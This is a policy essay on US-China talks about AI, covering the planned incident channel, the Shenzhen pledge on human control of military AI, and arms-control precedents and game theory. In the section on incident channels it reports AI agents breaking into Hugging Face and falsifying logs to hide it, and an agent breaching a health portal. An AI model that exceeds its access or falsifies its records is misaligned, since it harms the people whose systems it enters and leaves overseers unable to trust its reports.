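American and Chinese officials also met that month to discuss nuclear arms control, and have not done so since. China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). AI talks could also stop over a dispute unrelated to AI.

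The AI talks promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and Chinese officials complained about American chip controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the session as "setting up the table" and finds no major agreement in what the two governments published. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the two governments did not hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years.

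Biden and Xi made the only written commitment on military AI when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that military AI should be developed in a "prudent and responsible manner", but did not specify what either country would have to stop doing.

The sentence on nuclear weapons is clearer because it covers only the decision to use them, which very few people can make. It doesn't cover the steps before that decision. An AI system could read the radar data, conclude that 200 missiles were on their way and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might have little other information. This would still comply with the pledge, because the president would control the decision. A laboratory could also use AI to design the warhead without breaking the pledge. The two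 leaders did not provide for any way to check compliance.

### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that they had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In July the two governments still had not settled who would attend, according to Quartz (2026), and China wanted technical rather than political talks.

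China nevertheless sent He Lifeng, a vice premier. He and Bessent, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, held the first AI session during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They set up the dialogue under the existing trade mechanism, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). This gives AI a regular place in talks that both governments already value. But neither man runs an army or an intelligence agency, so the dialogue is an unlikely place to negotiate limits on how either uses AI.

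Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit later that week. The two governments published nearly the same text, as the passages in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* show.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
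| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The wording commits the governments to very little. They will "exchange views" in the dialogue and have agreed to "establish" a channel that did not yet exist. Neither text defines an incident or mentions weapons, intelligence or the armed forces in the passage on AI.

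The difference between "SI" and "AI" probably matters less than it seems, because both terms cover AI in general. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Still, an official on duty during a crisis shouldn't have to wonder whether an "SI incident" includes a fault in an ordinary AI system. A shared definition would settle this, whichever name each government preferred.

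China's foreign ministry said that China and the United States would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could help in a crisis caused by AI, but the ministry gave few details.

Bessent has described the dialogue's topics more fully than the summit texts do. In September he wanted protocols for runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* also mentions the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, which is the closest the planned agenda comes to weapons design.

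By 10 November Bessent also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods could be useful to both countries, but it could also be awkward, because a good test for dangerous hacking ability shows the other side what the testers know about hacking.

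Trump had ruled out anything more ambitious in September. The day after the summit ended, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also said he did not want to open American AI up to China while the United States was ahead. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

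### How an incident channel would work

If an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, the hospital would see an attack from American servers and might reasonably suspect the American government. An incident channel would let Washington quickly tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident, which company's system was responsible and how to stop it. One Chinese expert, whose views are summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, argues for better communication because a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

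Similar accidents have already happened, although not between the United States and China. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

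Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on what triggers a notice. When Bessent and He met on 20 September, they discussed a mechanism for AI incidents serious enough to be a matter of national security, according to Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Specialists who spoke to VOA offered more specific triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that hurt people or do major economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close.

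Triolo's trigger would produce earlier notices but many more of them, because even an agent that guesses a password and reads one private page has gained unauthorised access. If companies run millions of agents, even a very low rate of such events could make the serious notices hard to spot. Chan's trigger would produce fewer notices, but some would come only after the hospital had shut down. The governments could combine the two by requiring a notice when an agent gets into certain systems, such as hospitals, power grids and military networks, even if it has done no damage.

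Developers will often learn of an incident before their governments do. Triolo said that both countries would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments before the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other. The deadline for company reports would matter. In AISI's hardest hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to break into the simulated company. If developers had three days to report an incident, a similar agent could break into four such networks before its developer had to tell the government.

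Company reports would also miss many incidents involving open-weight models. When someone runs a downloaded Chinese model on a server in Brazil, the Chinese developer can't see what the model does. For these cases, governments would need to use the channel not only to send warnings but also, when under attack, to ask each other what they knew.

It is also unclear who would send a notice. Triolo suggested technical staff at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both countries, the officials who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those with authority often can't evaluate a frontier model. An office with only technical staff might understand the incident but wait hours for permission to send a message, while one run only by political staff could send it at once but get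 the facts wrong. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

A useful notice would reveal information. To help the hospital in Shanghai, American officials might have to identify the software flaw that the agent exploited, and Chinese hackers could then use the same flaw elsewhere. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful during tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

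Sisson's categories include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, but the channel is much less useful for attacks. A government that uses AI to break into a rival's ministry will not announce it. If the rival detects the intrusion and asks about it, the attacker can deny it or call it an accident. The rival would want evidence before believing an explanation, perhaps the agent's logs, but agents can falsify logs, as the Hugging Face agents did.

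When Washington and Beijing announced the channel in September, they did not set a start date, define the incidents that would justify using it or say what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). By 17 November the public still didn't know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

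### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the interview at length, and Bessent's wording changes during it.

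He began with the broadest version, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would permit autonomy in minor ones. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could comply with this by approving the start of an operation and leaving the rest to machines.

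VOA reported that the written statements released after the talks did not include the pledge, so nobody can tell which version the leaders agreed to. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has defined a "major" action or the human role it requires, or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The published Chinese accounts do not confirm it either. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Xi had used nearly the same words at the White House in September, when he said that the development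 of AI should be "always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xi's words read more like a standing Chinese position than a report of a new military agreement.

China's account of the meeting left out the pledge, but it also left out the trade truce, rare earths and chip controls, according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Those were live issues between the two countries, so the omission does not amount to a denial. Bessent's description may be accurate, but it is hard to hold China to a pledge that only the American side has described, in a television interview.

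Trump added at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI, because super intelligence (SI) "may be too super". In September he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

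### The pledge in practice

A drone swarm shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose a commander sends out 1,000 drones with orders to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, and the drones choose the vehicles themselves. This would meet the loosest of Bessent's versions, because a human launched the operation. Under the strictest, a person would have to take part in every decision to strike. If one officer spent ten seconds confirming each strike, the last drone would wait almost three hours. The swarm would lose most of its military value, and its communications would have to survive enemy jamming throughout.

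Centrum.cz also asks whether approval would cover a whole operation or each strike within it, and notes that the American administration has not answered. The American and Chinese armed forces both have reasons to prefer the looser option of approving only the operation. Seven weeks before Shenzhen, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao, a China expert at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries.

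It is unclear whether the pledge covers cyber operations. Bessent spoke only of military decisions and actions, but breaking into a ministry to copy its files is normally spying, and a civilian agency might do it. An army that used the same methods to switch off a power grid would have a harder time arguing that the pledge didn't apply.

Even if the pledge covered espionage, it might change very little. In the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, but people chose the targets and did the rest, so the campaign would arguably have complied with the pledge. The pledge would apply more clearly to an agent that went beyond its orders, for example by spreading from a military network into a hospital. But nobody would have chosen to break the rule, so better control of the agent would do more to prevent this than a promise by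 the two leaders.

The hardest case may be a commander who approves a machine's suggestions without examining them closely. Suppose a program proposes 120 targets and an officer approves them all in six minutes, or three seconds each. The officer has formally made every decision, but had time only to read a label and look at a picture, not to check whether the building is still a barracks or whether the program has confused two addresses.

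Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a conflict, and that governments should develop them "before paying a terrible price". A pledge meant to cover the target list would have to specify what the officer must see and how long the review must take, and protect an officer who says no. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them, and they would not bind China.

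All three cases concern weapons and software that already exist. Even the strictest version of the pledge would allow an engineer to use AI to improve a missile, or an analyst to use it to search intercepted messages, because neither is making a military decision of the kind Bessent described.

### The three-power declaration

Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first three-way meeting of the countries' leaders. In their joint *Declaration Toward Peace* they promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had last affirmed it together in January 2022, weeks before Russia's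 full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The declaration's key points, as the Arms Control Association reports them, include reform of the United Nations, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court, but not AI. The leaders set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks.

The promised dialogue could still take up AI, because a false alarm from an AI warning system is a nuclear risk. It would also include Russia, which was not a party to the statement on human control that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in 2024. Washington broke off strategic stability talks with Moscow after the 2022 invasion, so the three-power dialogue would again give them a forum where they could raise AI. An obvious first step would be for Putin to endorse the Lima statement.

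It is doubtful that the dialogue will get that far. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" for now, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. However, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the two countries first make deep cuts. Talks about AI in warning systems might also be easier for China to accept than talks about warheads, since they would not require it to reveal or limit the size of its arsenal.

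### The November session and the Miami summit

The dialogue's second session was due by the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November and had been preparing the agenda and the list of participants. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the session took place. The Korea Times had interpreted the promised "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, so officials could also claim that meeting fulfilled the September commitment.

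Even a successful session might have produced little to announce. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. An agreed list of events that trigger use of the incident channel would be more useful, because companies and officials would then know what they had to report.

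Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at December's G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. They could use the meeting to put the Shenzhen pledge in writing or explain the "joint guardrails", but they have not publicly committed to either. They will also have a more urgent matter to discuss, the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027. China's commerce ministry wants to settle its extension through high-level contacts before the end of the year.

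## When have rival powers accepted limits on weapons and spying?

Rival powers have accepted limits mostly on weapons that they could count from outside or inspect without exposing many other secrets. They have almost never agreed to limit spying. The nearest precedent, a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for their companies, did not last. AI is more like biotechnology and cyber weapons, which governments have struggled to limit, than like missiles.

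Within seven weeks in the spring of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements that would fare very differently: a biological weapons ban with no inspections, rules to prevent collisions between their warships, and limits on missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite.

### Missiles that satellites could count

In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could photograph missile silos but couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. The two countries' leaders signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on the same day as the freeze. It allowed each country to defend only two sites against missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors to visit the other country.

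The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when the Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better spy satellites for the later success of SALT I. *Dual Use Deception*, which Vaynman co-wrote, puts more weight on a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. By the end of the decade its missiles were going into underground silos, while space rockets stayed on open pads. Satellites improved in the same years, so we can't tell from SALT I which change had the larger effect. The answer matters for AI because better satellites can find a data centre but can't show whether its chips are being used to design a weapon.

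The launcher limit soon became a poor check on striking power, because SALT I did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile and both countries began fitting several. The American Minuteman III could carry three, so one silo could threaten three targets and still count as one launcher. A ceiling on training compute has the same weakness, because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

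Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two countries solved this by giving inspectors access to a single production site, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The inspections also had an end date. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 treaty.

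A better sensor would not have been enough if Soviet leaders had not also changed their minds about secrecy. Mikhail Gorbachev's government concluded that the Soviet military was using it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can make arms control possible. Governments that expect a rival to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

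The two parties to an agreement can also want different things from it. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows how the Nixon administration combined all three in the 1972 missile-defence treaty.

New START, the last of the nuclear treaties, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Russia suspended its part in this system in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two governments reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Russia had also offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States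 did the same, but says it got no reply (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*). Washington wanted China in any new agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump said in November that he wanted China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that Beijing had responded by asking whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. He called that "a hard thing" to do.

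New START expired even though the United States and Russia could still photograph each other's missile silos. Verification had made limits possible, but it was not enough to sustain them once the two governments no longer wanted the same deal.

Sceptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argue that the United States hesitates to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles partly supports this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

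### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans governments from making or keeping germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban has to depend on purpose because vaccine laboratories need some of the same germs. The treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

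The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

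The United States accepted a ban on biological weapons, even though it couldn't check whether others complied, because it was giving up little. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. AI is different because neither the United States nor China thinks it can do without it.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose its biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. *Dual Use Deception* counts the convention as an exception that fits its theory, because states agreed on a ban but failed to make it verifiable. This interpretation is convenient for the theory, but the Soviet programme supports it.

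A promise not to train AI for weapons design would be just as hard to verify. A developer could break it in an ordinary data centre, and a rival might find out only if an insider defected, as Pasechnik did.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline that followed in 1963 carried written messages by teletype. The United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In October 2016 President Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, according to War on the Rocks.

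Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet captains had to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal what they were doing, and refrain from simulating attacks on its ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go over that year's incidents. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and compliance was easy to check because the crew of the other ship could see a violation.

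The United States and China have a worse record with such arrangements. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, draws on his time as an American diplomat to list the ways these arrangements fail. China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. However, the two countries have kept some talks going, including consultations on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude that dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

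In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026), who studies cyber conflict, applies this history to the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September. She treats both as confidence-building measures and asks whether they could prevent a war that neither country wants. AI creates new ways for such a war to start by accident. She reports that in the spring of 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, an AI system produced false intelligence that almost led Washington and Beijing into war. She also cites research in which some language models leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

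Lonergan draws some optimism from the Soviet precedents, because Washington and Moscow built these channels while they were rivals. She also thinks the channels help when relations worsen, because a country that departs from agreed behaviour gives the other some early warning. But she has serious reservations. Voluntary measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document. They are also unlikely to deter aggression, and negotiators can come to value the talks more than the safety they were meant to bring. CNAS (2021) adds that today's international competition differs from the Cold War rivalry in which these measures became prominent.

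The Incidents at Sea Agreement may be a better model than the hotline, because it gave officers specific actions to avoid and a routine for discussing failures. AI incidents will be harder to review because the victim of an AI agent may not know who was running it, whereas a captain could read the name on the ship that cut across his bow.

### Spying

No treaty bans spying in peacetime. Governments punish foreign agents under their own laws and expel diplomats they suspect. Most international lawyers think spying does not by itself break international law, although the method might. For example, agents who broke into an embassy could violate a 1961 convention that protects its premises and archives. In wartime, the Hague Regulations of 1907 permit armies to gather intelligence but let the enemy put a captured spy on trial.

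The few limits on spying have been very narrow. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with East Timor's communications with its lawyers in a dispute between the two countries, after Australian agents raided one lawyer's office. Even allies have struggled to agree on broader limits. Germany sought a "no-spy" agreement with the United States after learning in 2013 that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, but Washington declined.

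Arms control has protected some spying because each government accepted being watched so that it could watch the other. In their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, such as spy satellites, or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. SALT II, a later treaty, also restricted the encryption of signals from missile tests.

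In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, American officials had discovered that hackers they linked to China had stolen records on about 22 million people from the federal personnel office. That theft would not have broken the pledge, because a spy agency wants such records for its own work.

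The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Either could explain part of the decline. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month the United States charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with stealing from technology companies. China denied the accusations.

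Kimmel calls the pledge "short-lived and unenforceable" and points out that neither country trusts the other to judge "intent". The evidence is consistent with a temporary improvement, but there is no way to tell how much of that improvement the pledge caused.

AI makes intent even harder to judge. The Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 targeted chemical manufacturers and technology companies as well as government agencies. If AI can copy and sort a company's files in an afternoon, the thief can decide later whether the files are more useful to an army or to a competitor.

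### How much inspection is safe?

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though both should save money by doing so and inspectors could catch cheating. They argue that inspectors who see enough to verify an agreement may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

They set this out in a mathematical model of two countries, one that may arm and one that monitors it. Leaving out the discount for future periods, the first country will keep the agreement if

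[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the monitoring country can offer in return for compliance, *G* is the gain from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying to build it.

Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and a secret effort has a 10% chance of success. Monitoring has to catch at least 44% of unsuccessful efforts. If the chance of success rises to 15%, monitoring has to catch at least 76%. A weapon that a country can develop quickly in secret therefore needs much closer monitoring.

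There is also a maximum safe level of monitoring, because once inspectors learn enough about the other country's weaknesses, their government may gain more by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the agreement. If that maximum is 60% in this example, a deal can work in the first case but not in the second.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials read the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, which helped lead to the 2003 war.

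In 1922, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without requiring inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch. Limits on armies and air forces between the world wars would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were.

The theory explains these cases well, but it assumes that restraint saves money. Developers sell AI, so a country that limits it gives up income as well as military power. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model does not cover this kind of sacrifice. They suggest that the interwar powers could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the cost to the economy might have been too high. A compute ceiling requires a similar economic sacrifice, but only from the few developers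 at the frontier.

### When military and civilian versions look alike

*Dual Use Deception* extends this theory to technology with civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 29 historical episodes, covering 24 weapons technologies, by how easy the military version is to recognise and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with monitoring from outside or restricted inspections |
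| **Military version hard to recognise** | 6 episodes, including nuclear material and chemical weapons. Some agreements, often with close inspection | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology shows that similarity between civilian and military uses doesn't by itself prevent an agreement. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, yet many countries let international inspectors in. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its reactor technology, but they would have learned little about West Germany's tanks or aircraft from visiting an enrichment plant.

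The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 but did not agree on limits. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans refused but couldn't find a way to prove it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections close enough to verify a ban would reveal too much about American satellites.

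### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe group AI with the five episodes in which agreement almost always failed, and expect the obstacles to AI limits to be "insurmountable". To recognise a military AI system, an inspector might need to examine its inner workings, which could expose other weapons and commercial products that use the same methods. But their prediction goes beyond their evidence, because they left out technologies that only support or form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors, and much of AI is of that kind. They say including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger, because no agreements limit them, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them.

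Lonergan likewise thinks that AI arms control faces problems with detecting cheating and disclosing secrets. She adds that great powers are reluctant to limit a technology whose military value they can't yet judge. *Dual Use Deception* treats that kind of uncertainty as less of a problem, since negotiators can write an agreement that allows for changes.

Large data centres are a more promising target for limits than the models inside them. Like interwar battleships, they are big, expensive and slow to build. Inspectors would not need to know what the chips were doing to check a limit on the number or size of data centres, just as the naval treaties limited a battleship's tonnage regardless of where it would sail. But a data centre, unlike a battleship, may serve hospitals and banks as well as an army.

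Using AI to design weapons has more in common with developing biological weapons. A small team can do the work on ordinary equipment, and whether the research is permitted may depend on the researchers' intentions. The Soviet programme shows the danger of relying on a promise in such cases.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, who judged a ban on all military AI infeasible in the 2022 CNAS study, consider how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible or destabilising it seems, whether the line between permitted and prohibited is clear, whether each side can check compliance, and how many countries have to take part. Simple prohibitions have tended to last better than rules with conditions. In the Second World War, the major powers largely kept poison gas off the battlefields of Europe, while rules requiring submarines to protect the crews of merchant ships soon collapsed. The 2024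 statement on human control over nuclear weapons is simple, as they recommend, whereas a rule about "major" military actions would leave commanders to argue about which actions count as major.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what AI does rather than who has it, so that each side can watch for the effects. Washington and Beijing could promise, for instance, to keep AI agents out of each other's nuclear command networks. But a victim can respond only after the damage is done. A victim of espionage may never notice, and a government that detects an intruder might keep quiet to protect the source that revealed the intrusion.

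## Why would each power accept limits, or refuse them?

Washington and Beijing could both gain from limits on AI if each trusted the other to keep them, but each suspects the other wants limits for its own advantage. American officials treat their country's lead in AI as the best defence against China, and Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for restraint as attempts to hold China back. A shared fear of losing control of AI could make restraint worthwhile for both, but President Trump has dismissed that fear as a hoax. Some strategists expect the two powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage rather than by agreement.

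### A game with two choices

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. The table gives the American payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the United States and China each rank the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is the better choice either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applies it to AI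 that can match people at most mental work.

If racing creates a danger for both countries, such as an AI system that nobody can control, both payoffs fall by 2 whenever at least one country races.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A country now does best to restrain itself if the other does, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2. If the other races, it still does best to race, because restraining alone would leave it facing the same danger and losing the contest. With these payoffs, each country should restrain itself if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

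In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a trust dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race risks a great-power war as well as a loss of control.

This result depends on how large each government thinks the danger is. If the shared loss is only half a point, racing alone scores 3.5, which is still better than the 3 for mutual restraint. One sceptical government is enough to prevent mutual restraint, because a rival that expects it to race will race too.

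Monitoring can make an agreement work even without a shared danger. In the first table, cheating is worth 4 if it goes undetected. If detection sets off the mutual race, which is worth 2, and the chance of detection is *q*, then cheating is worth 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average, or 4 − 2*q*. Complying is worth 3, so it is better only if *q* exceeds one half. A shared danger of half a point lowers that threshold to one quarter, so a moderate fear of losing control could make up for fairly weak monitoring.

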